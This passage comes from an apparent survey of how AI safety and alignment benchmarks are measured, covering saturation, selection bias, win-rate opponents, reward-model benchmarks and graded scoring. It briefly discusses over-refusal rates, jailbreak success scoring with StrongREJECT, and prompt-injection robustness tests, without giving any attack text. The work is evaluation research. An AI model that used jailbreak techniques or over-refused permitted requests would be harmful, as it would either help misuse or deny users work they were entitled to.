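Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on the harder set than on the English baseline. Its score appears to drop from 99.64% to 99.18% because the first figure includes other languages, and English was its weakest language on the baseline. The other three models lost between 0.2 and 0.4 points. The gap between the best and worst model was 0.88 points on both English sets, so rewriting the prompts created almost no headroom.

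Anthropic concludes that its models still perform strongly when the intent behind a request is hidden. Alternatively, hiding the intent may have made some requests less harmful, so that an ordinary helpful answer revealed less. To distinguish these explanations, people would have to check whether the rewritten requests still deserved a refusal.

The harder set changed the effect of reasoning. On the baseline, all four models gave harmless responses more often when they reasoned at length. On the harder set, the two Opus models still did, but Haiku's rate fell from 99.05% to 98.19% and Sonnet's fell slightly, from 98.44% to 98.35%. Haiku's overall average obscures how close it was to the Opus models in default mode.

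The new set's size made small differences between models easier to detect. Opus 4.5 led Opus 4.6 by 0.10 percentage points, which Anthropic found statistically significant. If each of the 70,000 harmful prompts ran once in each mode, the gap is about 3.0 standard errors. With 6,000 answers per model, it would have been about 0.6 standard errors. Almost all of the gap came from the reasoning mode, where Opus 4.5 scored 99.42% and Opus 4.6 scored 99.25%.

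That calculation treats every prompt as independent, although many were versions of the same original request. If each original had five versions and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would triple and the gap would shrink to about 1.75 standard errors. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would instead lower the variance, because it removes the variation in difficulty that both share. An evaluator who rewrites prompts should record which versions belong together and resample each group as a whole when estimating the error.

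Anthropic's reviewers read the answers and found no meaningful difference in safety between the two Opus models. One model gave one more harmful answer per thousand requests than the other.

### OpenAI's move to Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports safety results on two sets of prompts for ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks. The older set, the Standard evaluation, no longer gave a useful signal of small improvements, and OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing those results. Its replacement, Production Benchmarks, contains difficult multi-turn conversations that resemble those on OpenAI's live service. On both sets, the score is the share of answers that an LLM judge does not mark as unsafe.

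On the Standard set, ChatGPT agent scored 1.000 in six of eight categories and at least 0.988 in the other two. OpenAI describes it as equal to o3, an earlier reasoning model, on this set. On Production Benchmarks, the agent scored higher than o3 in all 11 categories. Its unweighted average was 0.900 against o3's 0.823, so it gave unsafe answers 10% of the time and o3 nearly 18%. The largest gap was in threatening hate speech, where the agent scored 0.891 and o3 scored 0.746.

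The same pattern appeared the following month with two models that OpenAI released for anyone to download. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both were generally within one or two points of o4-mini on the Standard set and tended to do significantly better than it on the new set, Production Benchmarks. An exception was violent illicit behaviour, where the smaller model did worse than o4-mini on the new set.

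In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the new set exposed regressions as well. OpenAI compared gpt-5-main, the faster of the two principal GPT-5 models, with its predecessor GPT-4o. In discussing the Standard results, OpenAI mentions only small differences in the handling of personal data, between gpt-5-thinking and o3, and attributes them to noise. On Production Benchmarks, gpt-5-main scored lower than GPT-4o in five categories:

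| Category | Was the decline significant? | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening hate speech | Yes | o4-mini scored similarly, at 0.724 |
| Sexually exploitative content | Yes | Reviewers judged the violations low in severity |
| Non-violent hate speech | No | Consistent with noise |
| Threatening harassment | No | Consistent with noise |
| Sexual content involving minors | No | Consistent with noise |

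gpt-5-main also improved significantly over GPT-4o on violent and non-violent illicit requests. OpenAI credits safe-completions, a form of training that rewards safe and helpful answers instead of teaching a model to either comply or refuse. That may be right, but the two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training. OpenAI separately cites controlled experiments that favoured the method.

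OpenAI said it would work on the two significant regressions. It had found no comparable target for improvement with the Standard set. In a later update, OpenAI reported that the score for sexually exploitative content rose from 0.785 for the August version of GPT-5 to 0.910 for an October version.

### The new test begins to saturate

Scores on parts of Production Benchmarks reached the maximum within a year. The table combines the results OpenAI published for GPT-5.1 Thinking in November 2025 with those it published in March 2026 for the same model and two successors.

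| Category | GPT-5.1, November | GPT-5.1, March | GPT-5.2, March | GPT-5.4, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.860 | 0.837 | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| Sexual content | 0.895 | 0.934 | 0.961 | 0.933 |
| Harassment | 0.747 | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 |
| Violence | 0.930 | 0.855 | 0.909 | 0.831 |

The extremism category no longer separates these models, but harassment scores still have room to rise. An average over all categories would hide this difference, as it did for HELM Safety.

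GPT-5.1's scores also changed between the two reports. Its violence score fell by 7.5 points, almost as much as the 7.8-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI warns that results vary and that its scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models. A gap between a November score and a March score could therefore come from a change in the test or the model version rather than a difference between the two models.

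Noise may partly explain the drop in the violence category. OpenAI reports significant improvements from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in non-violent illicit behaviour and self-harm, and describes the models as otherwise generally equal. If the drop was not significant and the samples were independent, the violence category had fewer than about 140 conversations per model. A hard test leaves room for scores to differ, but it may not detect the differences if it has few prompts.

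### Bias in tests built from older models' failures

OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that it built Production Benchmarks around cases its existing models had not handled well. This is an efficient way to find hard prompts, but it puts those older models at a disadvantage.

Suppose two models each fail 300 of 10,000 prompts. They fail 100 of the same prompts, and each fails another 200 that the other passes. They have the same failure rate, but a harder test built from the failed prompts will favor one model if it includes more of the other's failures.

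| Prompts in the test | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 97% | 97% |
| The 300 that A failed | 0% | 67% |
| The 300 that B failed | 67% | 0% |
| The 500 that either failed | 40% | 40% |

If two models, A and B, are equally safe but fail on mostly different prompts, a test built only from the failures of A, the older model, will make B look far safer than A. A test built from both models' failures would score them equally. But if that test has 500 prompts, a third model could pass all of them, fail 300 others that A and B both passed, and still get a perfect score.

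Chance failures add a second error. Suppose a model fails any prompt at random 3% of the time, and an evaluator collects its 300 failures from 10,000 prompts. If the evaluator runs the same model on those 300 prompts again, it will pass about 291. Comparing a new model's answers with the old model's recorded failures would therefore show a huge improvement even if the new model were no better. Rerunning the old model removes this error, but the old model is still at a disadvantage because the selected prompts also target its lasting weaknesses.

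ChatGPT agent's lead over o3 in all 11 categories may be partly due to selection bias, if o3 was among the models whose failures OpenAI collected. It is harder to attribute gpt-5-main's lower scores than GPT-4o in some categories to this bias, because if GPT-4o's failures helped to shape the set, the selection worked against GPT-4o.

Anthropic's harder set could have a milder form of the same bias. Its staff tried various ways of rewriting prompts to make a saturated test informative again. If they favoured the styles that made existing models refuse most, Opus 4.6 started with an advantage over the models that had guided the choice. This could have exaggerated its lead on over-refusal, though it's unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference by itself.

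When two alignment methods start from the same reference policy, a test built from that policy's failures can favour the method with the higher KL divergence, even though neither trained policy took part in the selection. A policy that stays close to the reference policy keeps more of its old failures, while one that moves further may replace them with new ones that the test doesn't contain. Collecting failures from both trained policies in the same way avoids this bias. A safer approach is to use the failures only to learn which kinds of request are difficult, then write new prompts of those kinds and keep every one, whether or not either policy fails it.

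A related problem arises when developers train a model to fix failures they have collected and then test it on similar ones, because the score then measures how well they fixed known problems. OpenAI acknowledges this for two tests of GPT-5.4's resistance to instructions hidden in emails and other outside material. Both tests used parts of the same data that OpenAI had drawn training examples from, so they can't show how the model handles new attacks.

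### Estimating failure rates in ordinary use

A hard test also overstates how often models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that error rates on Production Benchmarks don't represent average traffic, and for GPT-5.4 it piloted a second check that comes closer to doing so. OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.2 use, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 write a new final answer to each. An automatic labeller then checked the new answers for violations.

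From these conversations, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's answers would comply with its harassment policy before any other safeguards, which leaves 466 violations per million answers. On the hard prompts about harassment, 21% of its answers were unsafe, about 450 times that rate.

The representative sample better shows how large the problem is, but it is inefficient for comparing models. Reliably detecting a log-odds gap of 0.5 takes about 65 failures per policy, or about 140,000 conversations per policy at a rate of 466 failures per million. OpenAI uses the check mainly as a warning of large regressions. It isn't a perfect sample of future use, because traffic changes over time and GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier answers in each conversation.

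An evaluator can combine the two approaches by sampling hard prompts more heavily and weighting the results back. Suppose 1% of real requests are hard, and a policy fails 20% of those and 0.05% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.20 + 0.99 \times 0.0005 \approx 0.25\%.$$

Half the test can consist of hard prompts without distorting the overall estimate, but this requires a rule for what counts as hard that doesn't depend on which policy failed, and an estimate of how common hard prompts are.

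### Longer conversations

A conversation gives a model more chances to fail than a single request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, on child safety, the model gave harmless responses to 100% of single harmful requests without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). In longer conversations, where a simulated user gradually pushed for something harmful, it behaved appropriately 86% of the time. The 100% score doesn't prove that the failure rate on single requests is zero.

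The amount of headroom depends on whether the evaluator counts whole conversations or individual answers. Anthropic passes a conversation only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. In its newer simulated conversations, OpenAI reports the share of individual answers that comply with policy. If each answer in a ten-answer conversation has an independent 1% chance of breaking the rules, 99% of answers comply but only about 90% of conversations are free of violations. Counting whole conversations lowers the score without adding any information or reflecting any change in the model's behaviour, so scores calculated in different ways can't be compared.

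Conversations also cost more to run and grade, so there are usually fewer of them. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 98 scenarios ten times each and found no significant difference from Opus 4.5 in any of ten risk areas. With roughly 100 conversations per area on average, the test could have detected only a large difference.

### Strict grading and the system prompt

Grading answers to the same prompts more strictly can also create headroom. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes its grading of answers to single harmful requests as "deliberately conservative", to reveal a wider range of failures. Many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but included practical detail. In one, the model declined to give the dose a user had asked for but described how to make an injection safer.

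The test now covered 16 topics, and Anthropic ran it both without a system prompt and with the one used on claude.ai, its chat website.

| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
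| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.3% of harmful requests and Opus 5 on 3.7%. On claude.ai, which uses a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did better, failing on 0.5% compared with 1.5% for Opus 5. Both gaps are well outside Anthropic's margins of error. The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failures by a factor of about 11 and Opus 5's by about 2.5, and it made both models refuse slightly more harmless requests.

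The right order depends on the purpose. A company building its own product on the bare model needs the first comparison, while someone choosing a model on claude.ai needs the second. The first leaves more room for differences in harmless responses, but most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from one topic, illegal drugs. Strict grading penalizes a response with slightly too much detail as heavily as one with a dangerous instruction, so the larger gap isn't necessarily more serious.

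A comparison of training methods should use the same system prompt for every model, and ideally repeat the test without one. Anthropic's figures don't fully meet this condition, because each model on claude.ai has its own system prompt. The reasoning settings also differ, since Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers, while Opus 5's score without a system prompt averages results with and without reasoning.

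Scores also depend on the version of the test. In July, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate on claude.ai of 98.51% for Fable 5 and 98.54% for Opus 5. In September, Fable 5's figure was 99.54% and Opus 5's was still 98.54%. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of the evaluation. If it reran Fable 5 after an update but kept the old score for Opus 5, the one-point gap between them could come partly or wholly from the update. The same could apply to Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 on claude.ai, which is also about one point. To find out, Anthropic would have to rerun both models in each comparison on the same version of the test. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next upgrade in November, and any comparison with the newer model would likewise need new scores for the older ones.

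## Choosing opponents and test sets for win rates and reward-model accuracy

A win rate depends on the opponent as well as the prompts, so an evaluator can move a policy away from the ceiling by comparing its answers with better ones, which is quicker than writing harder prompts. A reward model's accuracy depends on how bad the wrong answers in the test set are, so using better wrong answers can move it away from the ceiling too.

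### How the opponent sets the ceiling

Applied to whole policies, the Bradley–Terry model gives a policy of strength $s$ this chance of beating an opponent of strength $o$:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(s - o)$$

A weak opponent therefore puts every good policy on the flat upper end of the S-shaped curve. The table compares two policies, half a unit apart, against each of four opponents. The last column gives the number of prompts each policy needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

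| Opponent, relative to the weaker policy | Weaker policy wins | Stronger policy wins | Prompts per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units weaker | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1,700 |
| 1 unit weaker | 73.1% | 81.8% | 360 |
| Equal | 50.0% | 62.2% | 255 |
| 3 units stronger | 4.7% | 7.6% | 1,090 |

The policies are the same in every row, but the gap between their win rates ranges from 1.8 to 12.2 percentage points. An opponent that is far too strong causes a floor effect, which is almost as wasteful as a ceiling effect.

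An evaluator comparing only two policies doesn't need an outside opponent and can match them against each other. The stronger policy should then win 62.2% of the time. Distinguishing that from 50% takes about 130 comparisons altogether, while the best row in the table requires 255 for each policy, or 510 in total.

### AlpacaEval's change of opponent

AlpacaEval, released in 2023, has an LLM judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent. The first opponent was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. On an early leaderboard, GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time, Claude 88.4% and ChatGPT 86.1%.

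GPT-4's win rate puts it almost exactly 3 units above text-davinci-003, as in the first row of the table. A model half a unit better than GPT-4 would have scored about 97.1%. With 805 instructions, its lead over GPT-4 would be only about two standard errors, so the test would have failed to detect it about half the time.

In January 2024, AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced text-davinci-003 with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent, partly "to make the benchmark more challenging". The same update also made GPT-4 Turbo the judge and counted its preferences as probabilities instead of wins and losses. A model's score can therefore differ between the two versions because of the stronger opponent, the new judge, or the new scoring method.

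GPT-4 Turbo, the opponent in AlpacaEval 2.0, was too strong for some comparisons. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) gave little weight to its AlpacaEval 2.0 results because the win rates of its baseline models were too close together. Researchers still use the benchmark to compare versions of DPO, as in *SP^2DPO* (2026). Whether the policies are close to GPT-4 Turbo in strength matters more than the benchmark's age.

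Choosing a better opponent doesn't correct a biased judge. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 64%, while prompting it to be concise lowered the rate to 23%. The request for detail raised the log-odds of winning by 0.58, which is more than the difference between the two policies in the table.

AlpacaEval now corrects for length by default. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then sets that difference to zero. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that the correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with human preferences on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

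### Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

MT-Bench, another popular test from 2023, has an LLM judge rate answers from 1 to 10, but many models got similar ratings. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, April 2024) introduced Arena-Hard to tell these models apart.

The researchers started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and grouped them into about 4,000 topics. A language model checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. On each of these 500 prompts, an LLM judge compares a model's answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, on a five-step scale from much better to much worse. It judges each pair in both orders, because LLM judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

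Li and colleagues measured separability, the percentage of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Among 20 models, separability was 87.4% on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the length correction, and 22.6% on MT-Bench.

This standard is strict because, if two scores have equal standard errors, their intervals stop overlapping only when the gap is about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary significance test. But a benchmark can separate two models with high confidence and still put them in the wrong order. The full paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), therefore also reports agreement with Chatbot Arena. A pair of models counts as +1 if the benchmark and Chatbot Arena separate it in the same order, −1 if they separate it in opposite orders and 0 if either can't separate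 it. The average was 90.9% for Arena-Hard and 26.6% for MT-Bench.

Some of Arena-Hard's advantage comes from its size. It uses 1,000 judgments per model, while MT-Bench uses 160, which alone could make the intervals up to 2.5 times narrower. In a second experiment, which isolates the effect of choosing prompts, Li and colleagues compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones from another collection of real conversations. Selection raised separability, the share of model pairs separated, from 75.6% to 86.7%, and raised agreement with Chatbot Arena's ordering of the models much more, from 36.4% to 88.6%.

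High separability among those 20 models also doesn't guarantee that Arena-Hard can separate two alignment methods. The models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, so many pairs were easy to tell apart, while two policies trained from the same reference policy are usually much closer. The best model on the first leaderboard already beat GPT-4-0314 82.6% of the time, so that opponent was becoming too weak for the top models.

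### Opponents of middling strength

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of opponent affects the ranking of models. They had five LLM judges compare every pair of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard's second version. They then checked how closely the ranking produced with each model as the only opponent matched the ranking from all the comparisons.

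Models in the middle of the ranking were the best opponents, and those at the top and bottom were the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, using the best opponent put about 16 more of the 231 pairs of models in the right order than using the worst, o3, which was the strongest model in the group. The choice of opponent changed the correlation with human rankings by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When judges compared every pair, the correlation differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges, so choosing the opponent carefully is at least as important as choosing the judge carefully.

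A prompt helps to show which of two models is better when the judge gives them different verdicts against the same opponent, for example when one beats the opponent and the other loses. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave little information about which of the others was better. On average, the judge gave two models different verdicts on 45% of prompts when the opponent was o3 and on 61% when it was the smaller o3 Mini.

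This greatly increases the number of prompts a comparison needs. Suppose one model gets the better verdict on 55% of the prompts where the verdicts differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that an evaluator would need 617 such prompts for an 80% chance of detecting its lead with a one-sided test. That means 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the opponent and 1,372 with o3, both more than the benchmark has. Using the size of each win as well as which model won reduces the number, but the evaluator would still need about 930 with a typical opponent.

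Evaluators can screen opponents on a small sample of prompts. Estimates of the share of useful prompts, made with ten prompts and three or more models, correlated at over 0.86 with the share on the full benchmark. The right opponent also depends on the models being compared. If they are all strong, a model from the middle of a general leaderboard will be too weak.

In alignment research, the usual opponent is the reference policy, a natural choice for measuring how much training helped. As methods improve, however, their win rates against it all approach 100%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing a new training method directly with the most similar existing one. For three models without a natural baseline, they recommend comparing all three pairs, which requires no more comparisons than testing each model against an outside one.

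### Inconsistent orders

Direct comparisons don't always produce a ranking. Suppose prompts come in three equally common types, and a judge ranks three policies A, B, C on the first type, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two-thirds of prompts. The judge is consistent on every prompt, but no policy is best overall. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same strength, which would hide the cycle.

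Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles among 20 models on AlpacaEval. When GPT-4 Turbo judged three models on a single prompt, its preferences were inconsistent in 4% to 8% of cases. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent in 21% to 23%. GPT-4 Turbo's inconsistencies were most common when all three models were similar in strength, as models trained with competing alignment methods often are.

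The cycles disappeared when results were averaged over all prompts and each pair was judged in both orders, but the win rates were still not fully consistent. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Only 20% of models kept the same rank when each of the 20 models served in turn as the opponent. Some of these changes in rank are probably noise, since models with nearly equal win rates swap places easily.

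Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results reduces the dependence on one opponent. With length-corrected preferences, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. That gain is small for the number of extra comparisons. Twenty models form 190 pairs, but only 19 if one of them is the fixed opponent. With 805 prompts, comparing every pair therefore takes about 153,000 comparisons instead of 15,300.

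Xu and colleagues also tested a smaller tournament that matches each new model with opponents close to its estimated strength. In a leaderboard of 20 models, a new model is compared with 5 opponents instead of 19. The rankings were almost as good as those from the full tournament.

### Comparing results after the opponent changes

As policies improve, an evaluator has to replace the opponent, and win rates against the old and new opponents are not directly comparable. In theory, log-odds can be used to convert between them. If a policy is 3 log-odds units above the old opponent and the new opponent is 2 units above the old one, the policy should beat the new opponent $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, of the time. AlpacaEval's length-correction model can similarly predict win rates against other opponents.

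Converting a win rate from an old opponent to a new one is least precise near the ceiling, where evaluators most need to do it. Suppose a policy and the new opponent each beat the old opponent 95.3% of the time, with a standard error of 0.7 points, as GPT-4 did on the early leaderboard. The policy's estimated win rate against the new opponent is then 50%, but if the errors are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 61%. Evaluators who keep every policy's answers can avoid the conversion by having the same judge compare them all with the new opponent's answers.

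### RewardBench scores near the maximum

Reward-model accuracy is the share of prompts on which a reward model gives the better answer the higher score. With two answers per prompt, guessing gives 50%. If the worse answers are obviously bad, every decent reward model scores close to 100%, just as every decent policy has a win rate close to 100% against a weak opponent.

RewardBench, released in 2024, has 2,985 prompts with two answers each, in four categories. Scores on it rose quickly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports results for 11 models, nine of which averaged between 89.4% and 93.6%. All 11 scored at least 94.1% in the ordinary chat category, but scores in the harder chat category still ranged from 76.1% to 89.7%. The paper's own method beat the next best model's average by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance on a test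 of this size.

The top of the RewardBench ranking may also have become misleading. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained language models with a selection of reward models and had people compare the resulting models on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models.

Frick and colleagues built a test partly from tasks with checkable answers. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt and generally kept only prompts where between 10% and 90% of the answers were correct. This removes prompts that give a reward model little to choose between. Because the selection depends on the models that wrote the answers, it avoids the bias of a test built from the failures of one of the reward models being compared.

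### What RewardBench 2 changed

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than RewardBench in two ways. Its prompts were newly written or collected, and about 70% of them are unpublished requests from real users, whereas RewardBench reused prompts from existing tests. Most prompts also have one correct answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. The 1,865 prompts cover six areas, including factual accuracy, precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter, and questions with several equally good answers.

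Scores fell by about 20 points on average from RewardBench to RewardBench 2. For example, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 93.1% to 73.1%. The extra wrong answers in RewardBench 2 could explain much of the drop. If a reward model picks the right answer in 93% of pairs, and the comparisons are independent, it would rank the right answer above three wrong ones $0.93^3$, or about 80%, of the time.

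By the same calculation, raising accuracy on pairs near the ceiling, from 93% to 94%, raises accuracy on groups of four from 80.4% to 83.1%. The gap is more than twice as wide, but random variation also increases so much that scoring the three pairs separately would be about as precise. The format's main benefit is that it gets three comparisons from each prompt.

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) compares two judges that scored almost the same on RewardBench but differed on RewardBench 2. DS-V4-Flash scored 89.7% on RewardBench, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with help from DS-V4-Flash, scored 89.4%. On RewardBench 2, excluding questions with several good answers, DS-V4-Flash scored 68.3% and the assisted Qwen model scored 74.8%. RewardBench may have compressed this difference, or it may not have tested the skills on which the judges differ.

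Parts of RewardBench 2 were close to saturation from the start. The best reward model in the paper averaged 84.1%, but it scored 96.7% on safety and 98.4% on staying on topic. It scored 66.3% on precise instructions, where most of the other leading models scored below 55%.

### Predicting results in best-of-N sampling and training

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores lead to better answers. For best-of-N sampling, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests. Each of 113 reward models then chose one answer per prompt. The average quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

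This check also needed headroom. The researchers first tried generating the answers with stronger models, but too many of the 16 were correct, so the reward model's choice among them mattered less.

They also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO using each of 17 reward models, and published the reward models' scores on both versions of RewardBench. The correlations below are calculated from the published figures, with and without three deliberately or unusually poor reward models.

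| Correlation between | All 17 reward models | Without the 3 poor ones |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench and best-of-N | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 and best-of-N | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RewardBench and PPO | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPO | 0.72 | −0.72 |

Across all 17 reward models, the old benchmark predicts both outcomes slightly better than RewardBench 2. Most of that success comes from identifying the three poor models, which is easy. Among the other 14, RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results better, though 14 models are too few to be sure. As with training checkpoints, the correlation near the top of the range is the one that matters for comparing strong models.

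Neither version predicts PPO results well among the better reward models. Nine of these models came from the same model family as the policy and were trained on data that covered the PPO prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%, but the policies trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on nine tests, so extra accuracy above a modest level made no visible difference.

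The negative correlations come mainly from the other five reward models, which had high scores but were a poor match for the policy or the training prompts. One, based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was the best of the 17 for best-of-N sampling. In PPO, it raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5, while a reward model that scored 17 points lower on RewardBench 2 raised it to 60.7. Malik and colleagues therefore advise against simply using the leaderboard's top reward model for PPO and suggest applying its training recipe to a model from the same family as the policy.

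## Using graded scores instead of pass or fail

Harder prompts and stronger opponents change the test so that scores fall further below the maximum. An evaluator can also keep the same prompts and answers but record more than whether each answer passed.

Suppose reviewers sort 1,000 answers to harmful requests from each of four policies.

| Kind of answer | Policy E | Policy F | Policy G | Policy H |
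|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly harmful | 18 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 490 | 490 | 900 | 300 |
| Refusal with useful, safe help | 490 | 490 | 100 | 700 |
| Harmless response rate | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Policies E and F have the same pass rate, but F gives six times as many seriously harmful answers. G and H never fail, but H is far more useful to someone with an innocent reason for asking. Grading the answers the evaluator already has reveals both differences. It requires more judgement, because graders have to agree on how good or bad an answer is as well as on whether it passes.

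### StrongREJECT and the earlier yes-or-no graders

Graded scoring changed the assessment of many jailbreak results in 2024. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and many papers had reported success rates near 100%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that the scoring had inflated these rates. Most earlier work recorded success as yes or no, and some graders counted any answer without an open refusal as a success, even if it was useless.

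StrongREJECT uses a rubric with three criteria. An LLM judge decides whether the model refused (1) or not (0), then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a 0–1 scale, the score is

$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Higher scores mean more help with a harmful request. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or 0.625.

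To test the rubric, the researchers had five people rate 1,361 answers and treated the median rating as correct. The table compares some of the graders with these ratings, also on a 0–1 scale.

| Grader | Kind of score | Average overstatement | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | Yes or no | 0.484 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4 Judge | Graded | 0.208 | 0.262 |
| HarmBench classifier | Yes or no | 0.013 | 0.090 |
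| StrongREJECT rubric | Graded | 0.012 | 0.077 |

Souly and colleagues then used the rubric to score 37 jailbreaks on three models. Most scored well below the success rates reported in the papers that introduced them. When the researchers tried to reproduce one reported rate of 43%, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. Jailbreaks that produced fewer refusals also tended to make the answers worse, so counting non-refusals overstated the effectiveness of the methods that looked strongest.

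The improvement came less from using a graded scale than from checking whether an answer gave real help with the request, which both StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier did. GPT-4 Judge used a graded scale and still overstated harm by 0.208, while the yes-or-no HarmBench classifier came almost as close to the human ratings as StrongREJECT's rubric did. The rubric's advantage was clearer on answers that people had rated at least partly harmful, where its average error was 0.196 and HarmBench's was 0.239. A second version of StrongREJECT, a small model fine-tuned on the rubric's scores, did no better than HarmBench on those answers.

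The StrongREJECT rubric scores every refusal 0, so it has a floor when used to compare alignment methods. Two policies that refuse almost everything will both score close to 0, and the grades add information only about their few failures. Not every test called StrongREJECT uses graded scores. In its report on GPT-5, OpenAI used the name for a pass-or-fail test, on which gpt-5-thinking scored between 0.995 and 0.999 and o3 between 0.985 and 0.995.

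Evaluators often check a graded scale against a yes-or-no grader. When failures are rare, the two can agree on most answers even if they disagree about which ones are failures, so a sample with many failures gives a more useful check. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compared StrongREJECT with a yes-or-no safety judge. When a safety prompt had made harmful answers extremely rare, the two agreed on most answers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower. For example, if two graders each flag 10 of 1,000 answers and never flag the same one, they agree on 98% of answers, but kappa is about −0.01.

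### Severity scales

A severity scale grades the harm an answer could do. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) uses four levels: negligible, low, moderate and high. Each level combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. This requires only one rating per answer, but a moderate harm that is very likely can get the same "high" rating as a catastrophic harm that is less likely. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) instead rates likelihood and severity separately, each from 1 to 7. This doubles the number of ratings, and the evaluator has to decide how to combine them.

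The numbers assigned to severity levels rank failures but don't measure how much worse one level is than another. Suppose that per 1,000 answers, policy J has 20 low-severity failures and policy K has 5 low-severity and 5 high-severity ones. If a low-severity failure counts as 1 and a high-severity one as 3, both policies total 20. If a high-severity failure counts as 10, K's total rises to 55. An evaluator can instead report how many answers reach each level or worse. A policy with fewer answers at or above every level is safer under any weights that increase with severity. Neither J nor K meets this condition, since J has more failures in total and K has more high-severity ones, so someone has to decide how much worse a high-severity failure is.

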